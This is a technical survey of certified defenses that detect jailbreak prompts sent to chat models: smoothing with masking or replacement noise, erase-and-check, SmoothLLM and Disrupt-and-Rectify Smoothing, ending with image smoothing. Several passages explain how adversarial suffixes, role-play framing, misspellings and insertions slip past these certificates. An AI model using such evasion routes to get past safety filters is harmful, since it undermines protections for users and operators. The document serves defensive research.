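v(i, j) = C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (|V| − 2)^(i+j−d) · α^i · (1 − β)^(d−i).

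The computation then depends only on the d changed positions, however long the prompt is. It builds on *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which introduced tight ℓ0 certificates for discrete inputs, based on likelihood ratios.

At equal clean scores, replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, as long as β is at most 1 − 1/|V|. Filling every mask in a masked copy with a random token, and randomly replacing the right tiny share of the visible tokens, reproduces the replacement kernel exactly. Any base model that reads replaced text is therefore equivalent to one that reads masked text and applies this step first. The worst case for masking is taken over all models that read masked text, including these, so the worst case for replacement cannot be worse.

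With a large vocabulary, replacement has only a tiny advantage over masking. Chen and colleagues computed both radii for six clean scores at β = 0.1 and at β = 0.25, and the radii differed in only one of the twelve cases. In that case, with β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754, the radius is 1 under masking and 2 under replacement. For two changed tokens, the guaranteed score is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ under masking, just below the threshold, and about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ under replacement, just above it.

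In practice the clean scores differ. A mask marks where a word is missing, but after random replacement the denoiser must also identify which words are wrong.

### More noise, smaller radius

At β = 0.1, the detectors reached the following average radii.

| Base detector | Masking | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

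A radius of 2 means that replacing any two tokens with any others cannot make the smoothed detector miss the request. Chen and colleagues then varied the noise rate for the detector based on Llama-3-8B.

| Noise rate β | Masking | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The radius falls with each increase in noise, even though more noise makes the requirement on the miss rate easier to meet. At β = 0.9, a detector may miss 90% of the masked copies and still certify one token. An average radius of 0.12 means that at most 12% of the requests met even this requirement. For the other 88% or more, the detector could not be shown to recognize the harm in more than about a tenth of the copies.

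The detector can still report an unattacked request whose certified radius is zero. At β = 0.5, a request with a clean score of 0.4 has no certificate, because its miss rate of 60% is above the 50% limit for a one-token certificate. But its score is almost 9,000 times the threshold, so the detector reports it. At β = 0.1, the detectors based on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o reported all 50 requests under both kernels.

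Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 halves the guarantee for these requests, and the lower clean scores can only make detection harder. More noise therefore has no benefit here, although operators often describe the choice of noise as a trade-off between a larger guarantee and better accuracy on unattacked inputs. The guarantee shrinks long before detection fails.

### The number of words that reveal the harm

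Let K(x) be the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves a harmful request without evidence of harm. Chen and colleagues call the tokens in such a smallest set critical. Masks cover all K of them with probability β^K, and a detector that finds no evidence of harm in such a copy calls it safe. Its clean score can therefore be at most

p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

The miss rate is at least β^K, so the condition for certifying d tokens requires β^d ≥ β^K + τ > β^K. Since β is less than 1, d must be smaller than K. The masking radius is therefore at most K − 1 at every noise rate.

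Chen and colleagues reach the same number from the meaning of the request alone and call it the *Human Bound*. If the smallest critical set in a request has K tokens, an attacker who may change all K can remove the harm, so a correct judge would no longer call the request harmful. They marked a smallest critical set in each of the 50 requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. At β = 0.1, the masked detectors based on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o average 1.82 to 2.00, close to this limit.

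The full radius, K − 1, doesn't depend on β, but the radius the detector reaches falls as β rises because the detector has less room for other errors. It cannot avoid missing a share β^K of the copies, and to reach the full radius it may miss at most β^(K−1), apart from the small threshold. This limit is 1/β times the unavoidable share, so it is ten times as large at β = 0.1, twice as large at β = 0.5, and only 11% larger at β = 0.9. With so little room, any further weakness, such as a poor guess by the denoiser, reduces the radius by one token.

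Some of these further misses are unavoidable too. Suppose a request contains three words, any two of which together reveal the harm. Removing two of them removes the evidence, so K is 2 and the radius can be at most 1. An ideal detector misses every copy in which masks cover two or three of the words, which happens with probability 3β² − 2β³. This is 2.8% at β = 0.1, below the 10% allowed for one token, and 16% at β = 0.25, where 25% is allowed. At β = 0.5 both numbers are 50%, and the threshold makes the certificate fail. The certificate also fails at higher β, even though the detector makes no mistakes.

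The values of K are less certain than the proofs that use them. Chen and colleagues annotated each request once themselves, and no independent annotators repeated the work. The definition of K also leaves room for disagreement. In their example, a request needs both a harmful action and a target, and they set K to 2. If removing either one were enough to leave the request without evidence of harm, K would be 1.

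The limit K − 1 applies to the detector only if it agrees with the human judgment once the critical tokens are gone. With GPT-4o as the denoiser, the average radius under masking was 2.76, above the annotated 2.12, because GPT-4o can restore a harmful reading from the surrounding words. Such a detector may still flag a request after an edit has made it harmless.

### The ceiling set by the threshold

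Too little noise also limits the radius. Suppose the detector recognizes every noisy copy, so that p_A is 1. The radius formula then becomes

R = ⌊log τ / log β⌋.

With logarithms to base 10, log τ is −4.34. The ceilings are as follows.

| Noise rate β | log τ / log β | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.34 / 2.00 = 2.17 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 4.34 / 1.30 = 3.33 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4.34 / 1.00 = 4.34 | 4 |
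| 0.25 | 4.34 / 0.602 = 7.20 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4.34 / 0.301 = 14.4 | 14 |

These ceilings follow from the formula, but Chen and colleagues do not list them. A sample of a million copies can prove only that p_A is at least 0.9999954, not that it is exactly 1, but the whole numbers in the last column stay the same with this lower value.

The certified radius under masking therefore has two upper limits. The critical tokens limit it to K − 1, and the margin for error shrinks as β rises. The threshold limits it to log τ / log β, which grows with β. More noise helps when a request has many critical tokens, because the threshold limit is then the lower of the two. When a request has few, K − 1 is lower, and more noise only makes it harder to reach.

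Chen and colleagues recomputed the radii at β = 0.1 for several thresholds, using the stored results of the detectors based on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o. The clean scores, which average 0.951 under masking and 0.945 under replacement, are the same at every threshold.

| Threshold τ | Ceiling at β = 0.1 | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
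| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At τ = 0.1 no request has a guarantee, because changing one token leaves an overlap of only 0.1. Raising the threshold to 1% to reduce false alarms would shrink the radius by almost half.

Each time the ceiling drops by one, from 4 down to 1, the mean radius under masking drops by about 0.25. We would expect this if about a quarter of the requests reached the ceiling of 4, most of the others had a radius of 1, and about a tenth had a radius of 0. Such a mixture gives averages of 1.64, 1.39, 1.14 and 0.89, almost exactly those in the table. The average of 1.64 tokens therefore describes few individual requests. More noise might increase the radius for the quarter at the ceiling, but the majority could lose their single certified token.

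Using fewer samples also reduces the radius. With 10,000 copies per request, the mean masking radius is 1.39, the same as after raising the threshold to 0.0001. Even if the detector flags all 10,000 copies, the confidence bound still allows a possible miss rate of 0.00046. Adding this to the threshold lowers the maximum radius from 4 to 3. With 100,000 copies, the sum is 0.000092, just under the 0.0001 limit for a radius of four tokens, and the mean radius is back at 1.64.

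### Requests repeated several times

If the two limits explain the results, requests with more critical tokens should do better at a higher noise rate. Chen and colleagues created such requests by writing each original request 2, 3 or 5 times in a row, which multiplies K by the same number. They again used the detector based on Llama-3-8B.

| Repetitions | Mean K − 1 | Masking, β = 0.1 | Masking, β = 0.25 | Replacement, β = 0.1 | Replacement, β = 0.25 |
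|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 3.82 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 3.94 | 6.62 |

β = 0.1 gives the larger radius when the request appears once in the prompt, and β = 0.25 does when it appears two or more times. At β = 0.1, the radius stops growing just below the ceiling of 4, however often the request is repeated. At β = 0.25, it approaches the ceiling of 7. An average of 6.84 means that most requests reached 7, which requires the detector to miss no more than six of the million noisy copies. When the request appears five times, a quarter of the tokens can disappear without hiding its meaning.

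Chen and colleagues also compute a *Bayesian Bound*, the radius that the certificate would give if p_A had its highest possible value of 1 − β^K. They use the replacement kernel at β = 0.25. The bound is 2.10 for single requests and 7.96 for five repetitions, so its distance from K − 1 grows from 0.02 to 6.64. (It can exceed the ceiling of 7 because, for large K, it assumes a clean score closer to 1 than a million samples could prove.)

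The growing gap comes from the threshold τ. If the operator could lower τ without limit, the corresponding bound for masking would rise to K − 1 for any number of repetitions. The paper instead attributes the gap to noise that ignores meaning, and says this noise is more likely to remove the information that reveals the harm when requests are longer. Its formula for p_A implies the opposite for these prompts. At β = 0.25, a request with K = 3 loses all its critical tokens in 1.6% of noisy copies. After five repetitions, K is 15 and the chance is less than one in a billion.

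The experiment isolates the effect of K, but few real prompts resemble the ones it uses. A long prompt may contain a single harmful phrase among many harmless sentences. K is then as small as in a short request, and more noise does the same damage. The operator also gains nothing by repeating the user's message before adding noise. Repeating it five times would also repeat every change the attacker made, so a radius five times as large would cover the same number of changes to the original message.

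### Changes that the guarantee does not cover

The certified radius counts the positions where a token has been substituted. Chen and colleagues do not certify insertions or deletions. If an attacker adds one word at the start of a request, every later token shifts, so the original and edited requests may differ at almost every position. The certificate then gives no guarantee, even though a reader would call the edit tiny.

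A misspelling can have the same effect. Tokenizers split unusual strings into more pieces than familiar words, and even an extra space can change how they divide the text. A misspelled "hack" may take up two or three tokens instead of one and shift the position of every token after it. A radius of two tokens therefore does not guarantee protection against two arbitrary misspellings. Chen and colleagues also certified a detector using character-level noise, as in SmoothLLM, an earlier defense. With Llama-3-8B, this detector reached an average radius of 3.16 characters, again for substitutions only.

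Many successful attacks on chat models are much larger than any of these radii. People write long role-playing scenarios around a harmful request, and optimization programs typically append about 20 tokens. For appended text, Chen and colleagues use a different setting, in which noise leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged and a higher noise rate increases the radius.

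## Adversarial suffixes and noise confined to part of the prompt

In a suffix attack, the attacker appends a string of tokens to an unchanged harmful request to stop the model from recognizing or refusing it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which 20-token suffixes cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16%.

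Adversarial suffix attacks add text only at the end of the prompt. Noise in the opening hides evidence of harm from the detector without protecting against the attack, because the attacker changes nothing there. The operator can therefore leave the opening unmasked and mask the rest as heavily as needed.

### Noise after a fixed prefix

Suppose each position i has its own masking rate β_i. The overlap of two messages is then the product of β_i over the positions where they differ. Suppose also that β_i is 0 for the first ten tokens (the *prefix*) and β for all later ones. Messages with the same prefix that differ in d later tokens still overlap by β^d, but messages with different prefixes do not overlap at all, however large β is.

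Confining the noise to the later tokens removes the conflict in the earlier example, where heavy masking limited the attacker's influence but also brought the scores for requests to hack into and to log into a corporate network close together. If the decisive word is in the prefix, the base detector always sees it, and the two scores can stay at 1 and 0. At β = 0.9, changing one later token still lowers the score by at most 0.10.

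Chen and colleagues tested this arrangement with their detector based on Llama-3-8B. They kept the first ten tokens of each AdvBench request, appended 20 repetitions of a padding string, and added noise to everything after the tenth token. The noise has to cover the rest of the request as well as the padding, because an operator cannot tell where a request ends and a suffix begins. They used the same threshold τ as before and again took a million samples per request. In the table, the ceiling is the largest radius that τ allows under masking when the clean score is perfect.

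| Noise rate β | Masking, whole prompt | Masking after the prefix | Replacement after the prefix | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.00 | ∞ | ∞ | none |

More noise shrinks the radius if applied to the whole prompt, but enlarges it if the prefix is left unchanged. With character-level noise after the prefix, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the radius from 2.93 to 7.13 characters.

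The masking radii lie close to their ceilings, so the detector must recognize almost every noisy copy. At β = 0.5, it can miss only two copies in 10,000 to reach a radius of 12. AdvBench requests are short, and their first ten tokens probably contain enough evidence of harm in most cases.

None of the finite averages reaches 20 tokens, the usual length of an optimized suffix. The ceiling reaches 20 tokens at β ≈ 0.61, but only for a detector that misses almost none of the copies. At β = 0.9, a detector could miss 12% of the copies and still certify 20 tokens.

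Even then, a radius of 20 would not cover every suffix of 20 tokens, because the radius counts tokens substituted in the region after the prefix. Appending a token counts as one substitution only if messages are padded to a fixed total length, so that each new token replaces a padding token. Chen and colleagues warn that their radius does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix.

### A score that is constant only where the attacker can write

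At β = 1, masks cover every token after the prefix. The smoothed score is then the base model's output for the first ten tokens followed by a row of masks, and no substitution after the tenth token can change it. If this score reaches τ, the certified radius is unlimited. If it doesn't, the radius is zero. (Under replacement, the score can still change at β = 1, but by too little to matter unless it is very close to τ.)

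Masking the whole prompt at β = 1 also stops any attack from changing the score, but only by giving harmful and benign requests of equal length the same score. With a fixed prefix, the guarantee is unlimited because the score is constant over everything the attacker can write. The score still varies with the first ten tokens, which lets the detector tell harmful requests from benign ones.

The ∞ in the table is a poor measure of how well this works, because a single request with an unlimited radius makes the average infinite. The average would be the same whether the detector recognizes all 50 requests from their first ten tokens or only one. The share of requests with an unlimited radius would be a better measure. The sweep also covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many benign ones the detector would flag.

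A detector that uses only the first ten tokens will make errors on both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose two messages begin "Please give me clear step by step instructions to kill", and one continues with "my neighbor" and the other with "a frozen program". If each word is one token, the two messages have the same ten-token prefix, so at β = 1 they get the same score and the detector must flag both or pass both.

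Similarly, if a harmful request follows ten words of greeting, the detector has only the greeting to score. The request's clean score will probably fall below τ, in which case its certified radius is zero. The certificate is still correct, but the request gets through without any attack. When all the evidence lies after the prefix, noise does the same damage as in a detector that masks the whole prompt, and the limit of K − 1 applies again.

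An unlimited radius can also guarantee the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to refuse and to explain why the request is dangerous. With this suffix, the whole message is plausibly benign and a good judge would let it pass, but a detector with an unlimited radius must still flag it. Since the suffix is only nine words long, even a radius of 12 tokens may cause the same error.

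### Erasing the suffix instead of masking it

Kumar and colleagues obtain a guarantee against suffixes without any random noise. Their procedure, *erase-and-check*, runs a safety filter on the full message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a maximum erase length of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 versions, the procedure reports the message as harmful.

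The proof is short. If an attacker appends m tokens to a request P, and m is at most d, then erasing the last m tokens gives back P itself. So if the filter flags P, the procedure also flags P with any suffix s of up to d tokens. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this means

E[erase-and-check(P + s)] ≥ E[filter(P)].

The operator only has to measure how often the filter flags harmful requests that nobody has attacked. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. These detection rates are also the certified accuracies for every choice of d.

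Chen and colleagues describe erase-and-check as random deletion with an extremely low threshold, although the original procedure checks every version instead of sampling. Their description helps explain why the certificate is so strong. If the d + 1 versions are treated as equally likely noisy copies, with d = 20, then a request and the same request with a 20-token suffix share only one copy, the request itself, so their overlap is 1/21. An operator who knew only the average score could guarantee at least one flagged version after the attack only if the filter flagged all 21 versions of the unattacked request. Kumar and colleagues need the filter to flag only the full request, because they use the filter's answer on that copy instead of an average.

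Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, because a benign message has to pass all d + 1 of them. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would block 19% of benign messages at d = 20 if its errors were independent. The errors in Kumar and colleagues' tests evidently weren't independent. With Llama 2 as the filter, more than 97% of 520 safe prompts written by ChatGPT passed at every erase length up to 30. With DistilBERT, more than 98% of 120 such prompts did. Truncation can make a benign request look harmful, as when the request about the frozen program loses its last three words, so Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

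Attacks that place text elsewhere require many more checks. If the attacker may insert one block of up to d tokens anywhere in a message of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows in proportion to n·d. Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in this setting, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker may scatter d tokens through the message, the number of versions grows like n^d. Checking one prompt with DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

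Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions is faster but gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues found that this caught more than 90% of attacked prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Only one version restores the original request exactly, and a 30% sample includes it only 30% of the time, so the filter must have flagged many requests that still had part of the suffix or had lost their last words.

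In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that erase-and-check harmed benign users far more than the earlier test had suggested. They used 541 benign instructions with specific requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. Erase-and-check cut accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3% for Vicuna-7B and from 63.2% to 47.2% for GPT-3.5. In the original procedure, a message that passes the filter reaches the model unchanged, so only false alarms can lower accuracy. If Lin and colleagues ran it that way, the filter blocked about half of the instructions that Vicuna would have followed correctly. The 97% measured on ChatGPT's safe prompts may therefore be much too optimistic for other benign requests.

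When d equals the length of the message, the filter checks every possible beginning, and the guarantee covers suffixes of any length. As β approaches 1, fixed-prefix smoothing approaches the same kind of guarantee. Erase-and-check has the same weakness, since it must flag a harmful request even if the suffix makes the whole message benign.

### Smoothing the model that answers

The defenses described so far decide whether a request is harmful before a chat model answers it. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead adds noise to the chat model's own input. The method makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each. It can replace characters at random positions, insert new ones, or replace one contiguous block. The model answers every copy, and a judge function decides whether each reply is a jailbreak, meaning that it contains the harmful content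 the attacker wanted. The method then returns one of the replies that agree with the majority vote.

Robey and colleagues based this defense on the observation that optimized suffixes are fragile. With some types of noise, changing 10% of a suffix's characters lowered the attack's success rate to below 1%. But the operator doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so the noise has to cover the entire prompt. Even a harmless user therefore gets an answer to a corrupted copy of their question. Robey and colleagues point out that changing every character would defeat the attack completely but leave the model only nonsense to answer.

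They describe the resulting loss on four standard language benchmarks as "modest, yet non-negligible" and report that well-chosen settings can reduce it. Lin and colleagues measured a much larger loss on their benign instructions, where SmoothLLM lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 38.1% to 19.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 61.6% to 31.3%.

SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that a suffix is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. The defense then works whenever enough noisy copies have at least k changes in the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular k. It decayed exponentially, and for random replacements on Llama-2 the fitted curve was

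success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore call a suffix *(k, ε)-unstable* if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once noise has changed at least k of the suffix's characters. Setting ε to zero recovers the original certificate. On the fitted curve, ε = 0.05 requires k = 6. No k achieves ε = 0.01, because the curve never falls below 1.3%.

Let r be the probability that a single noisy copy yields no jailbreak. If the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the noise changes M = qm characters, then

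r ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where the sum runs over all i from k up to the smaller of M and m_S. Each term is the probability that exactly i of the changes fall within the suffix. The bound assumes the worst about copies with fewer than k changes there, counting all of them as jailbreaks.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra use a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100. For this prompt, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives the values below. The last column is the share of five-letter words that the noise leaves intact.

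| Share of characters changed, q | At least 6 changes in the suffix | Lower limit on r | Five-letter words intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 0.36 | 77% |
| 10% | 98% | 0.93 | 59% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 0.95 | 32% |

At q = 5%, the lower limit on r is below one half, so a majority vote has no useful guarantee, and taking more copies only lowers the guaranteed success rate. At q = 10%, three copies are enough to guarantee a 98.6% probability of a successful defense. Raising q to 20% hardly improves the guarantee but destroys almost half of the words still intact at 10%.

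These probabilities are less reliable than they look, because the voting formula requires r for each individual suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from success rates averaged over many attacks. If 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 5%, but those suffixes defeat the vote every time, however many copies the operator makes. The certificate also assumes that attackers do not adapt their suffixes to the defense. Erase-and-check, in contrast, gives a guarantee for every suffix up to the chosen length, however the attacker found it.

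### How much noise a vote needs, and what repair changes

Lin and colleagues derive a minimum noise level for any defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies. Let r(q) be the probability that the model refuses one copy with a share q of its content disrupted. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent samples can fall below its expected value, they show that at least half of N copies lead to refusals with probability at least 1 − δ if

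r(q) ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

For a 95% guarantee, r(q) must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. With fewer than six copies, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Lin and colleagues also tested a faster version with two copies, which therefore has no guarantee, but it reduced the success rate of optimized suffixes on Llama-2 from 49.4% to 1% or less.

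The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although the paper presents it as a requirement and calls the bound tight. An exact binomial calculation shows that with ten copies, r(q) = 0.70 is already enough for a 95% guarantee.

To turn this into a condition on the noise, Lin and colleagues assume that the model never refuses the undisturbed attack, so r(0) = 0, and that r(q) is at least Lq for some constant L. The noise must then satisfy

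q ≥ (1 / 2L) · ( 1 + √( (2/N) · ln(1/δ) ) ).

Suppose each additional percentage point of disruption raises the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points, so that L = 10. With ten copies and a 95% guarantee, q must be at least 8.9%. Lin and colleagues call L a Lipschitz constant, which is normally an upper bound on how fast a function can rise, but their proof uses L as a lower bound on how fast the refusal rate rises. An operator would have to measure L for each kind of attack. The theorem gives a minimum noise level but doesn't cover benign requests, so it doesn't show whether a model can still answer ordinary questions at that level.

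Lin and colleagues designed their own method, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, to make the required noise tolerable. It disrupts characters and words in each copy, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for instance by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarizing it. They argue that rewriting changes the attacker's text further, which increases L. If L doubled to 20 in the example, the required noise would fall from 8.9% to 4.4%.

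One version of the method picks the rewriting operation at random. The other uses a small network to pick it, trained with rewards for both blocking attacks and answering benign requests well. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the 541 benign instructions.

| Model | No defense | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Repair, random choice | Repair, trained choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 | 36.7 |
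| Llama-2-7B | 36.6 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 | 34.4 | 31.3 | 52.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

With a random choice of operation, the method avoids 58% to 70% of the accuracy loss that SmoothLLM causes. With a trained choice, accuracy stays within four percentage points of the undefended model's. In Lin and colleagues' example of the request for a lowercase letter, the model ignored the lowercase requirement after disruption but followed it after repair.

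These gains may not be due to repair alone. When the vote is to accept a request, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing answers it in its original wording, whereas SmoothLLM answers a noisy copy. Lin and colleagues also tested their method without repair, but they report only attack success rates for that comparison. For optimized suffixes against Vicuna, the rate was 7.2% without repair, 3.4% with repair by randomly chosen operations, and zero when the choice of operations was trained.

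The defense is weaker against attacks that rewrite the whole request in natural language. With the trained choice of operation, one such attack still succeeded against Vicuna 20% of the time, and another succeeded 38% of the time. These attacks have no fragile suffix for the noise to break, so the refusal rate probably rises more slowly with q. The theorem's guarantee would then require more noise, which may make the request unreadable before the guarantee applies.

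## Gaussian noise on photographs

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph, so the operator adds noise to all of them. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on two image collections. Each increase in noise lowered clean accuracy and the share of images certified at small radii, but raised the share certified at large radii. Simple geometric examples help explain these results, and why some classes disappear from the classifier's output at much lower noise levels than others.

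### Accuracy at each noise level

For each noise level σ, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network on images with that much noise, then smoothed it with the same σ. They certified 500 ImageNet photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the table gives percentages.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
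| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

They also certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
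| 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

On CIFAR-10, the curves for neighboring noise levels cross at a radius of about twice the lower σ. The curves for 0.12 and 0.25 cross near r = 0.25, those for 0.25 and 0.5 near r = 0.5, and those for 0.5 and 1 near r = 1. To certify a radius of 2σ, an image needs a clean score p_A of 0.977, but with twice the noise it needs only 0.84. Below the crossing point, the lower noise level certifies more images because it destroys less of each picture. Above it, the higher noise level certifies more because the required score is lower.

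On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 certifies 29% of the images at r = 1.5, and σ = 1 certifies 26%. With 500 images, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so this lead is not conclusive. But the lower noise level certifies more images at every radius in the table until its certified accuracy drops to zero. The advantage of heavy noise on ImageNet therefore comes mainly from that sudden drop, which is a result of sampling.

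### The sampling ceiling

The cap of about 3.8σ on the certified radius depends on the number of noisy copies, n. Suppose all n receive the correct label. If the true p_A were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so at an error rate of α the operator can rule out only values of p below α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can prove is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This ceiling applies even when the base model gives the same answer everywhere, so no attack could succeed. With α = 0.001, the ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies.

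| Noisy copies n | Largest provable p_A | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With 100,000 copies, the ceiling is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. In both tables, the zeros begin at the first listed radius above the ceiling.

Proving a radius of 3 at σ = 0.5 would take about seven billion copies, all with the correct label, because 3 is then six standard deviations. At the speed Cohen and colleagues report, 110 seconds for 100,000 copies, this would take about three months for one photograph. At σ = 1, about 5,100 copies would be enough if all of them had the correct label. Heavier noise therefore makes a large radius provable with far less computing time, but it lowers accuracy.

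### An interval and a straight boundary

To separate the effect of sampling from that of the noise itself, let the input be a single number. The base model assigns it to an inner class if it lies within w of zero and to an outer class otherwise. At the center of the interval, the clean score is the share of noisy copies that stay inside,

p_A = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1,

and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The smoothed function also has its own inner class, the inputs for which more than half of the noisy copies fall inside the interval.

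| Noise level σ | p_A at the center | Certified radius at the center | Sampling ceiling | Half-width of the smoothed inner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1w | almost 1 | 0.99w | 0.38w | 1.00w |
| 0.25w | 0.99994 | 0.96w | 0.95w | 1.00w |
| 0.5w | 0.954 | 0.85w | 1.91w | 1.00w |
| w | 0.683 | 0.48w | 3.81w | 0.93w |
| 1.4w | 0.525 | 0.09w | 5.34w | 0.48w |
| 1.5w | 0.495 | none | – | class gone |

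With an exact p_A, the radius falls with every increase in σ. An operator with 100,000 noisy copies can claim only the smaller of this radius and the ceiling set by the number of copies. The claimable radius rises until σ is about a quarter of w, after which more noise reduces both it and accuracy. If inputs of the inner class are spread evenly over the interval, a classifier smoothed at σ = 1.4w misclassifies 52% of them, and even the input at the center has a radius of only 0.09w. At σ ≈ 1.48w the inner class disappears, so the classifier gives every input the same answer.

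The certified radius understates how stable the prediction is. At σ = 1.5w, the outer class wins at the center with a score of 0.505, so the certified radius is 0.02w, although no change to the input, however large, could alter the prediction. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to prove that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the true safe distance is infinite.

A straight boundary behaves very differently. Suppose the base model computes a weighted sum of the pixels and chooses between two classes according to whether the sum exceeds some value. The images in each class then fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For an image at distance m from the boundary, p_A is Φ(m/σ), so

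R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m.

The radius equals the true distance to the boundary at every noise level. The prediction, and therefore clean accuracy, also stays the same, because more than half of the noisy copies always fall on the image's side of the boundary. Heavier noise does lower the clean score, from 0.98 at σ = 0.5m to 0.60 at σ = 4m.

Only sampling limits the choice of σ here. If σ is below about 0.26m, the ceiling is smaller than m. If σ is 100m, p_A is 0.504, and 100,000 copies are too few to show that it is above one half. Values between about 0.5m and 4m work well. So the trade-off between noise and accuracy depends on how the boundary curves around the class, and it does not hold for every classifier.

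A single corner in a class boundary is enough for smoothing to cause errors. In a simple example, an image belongs to a class only if two weighted sums are both positive, and the two boundaries meet at a right angle. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an image at distance a from both boundaries stays in the class with probability Φ(a/σ)², which exceeds one half only if a is greater than 0.545σ. The tip of the class therefore retreats by 0.77σ along the diagonal, and the smoothed classifier mislabels images near the original tip.

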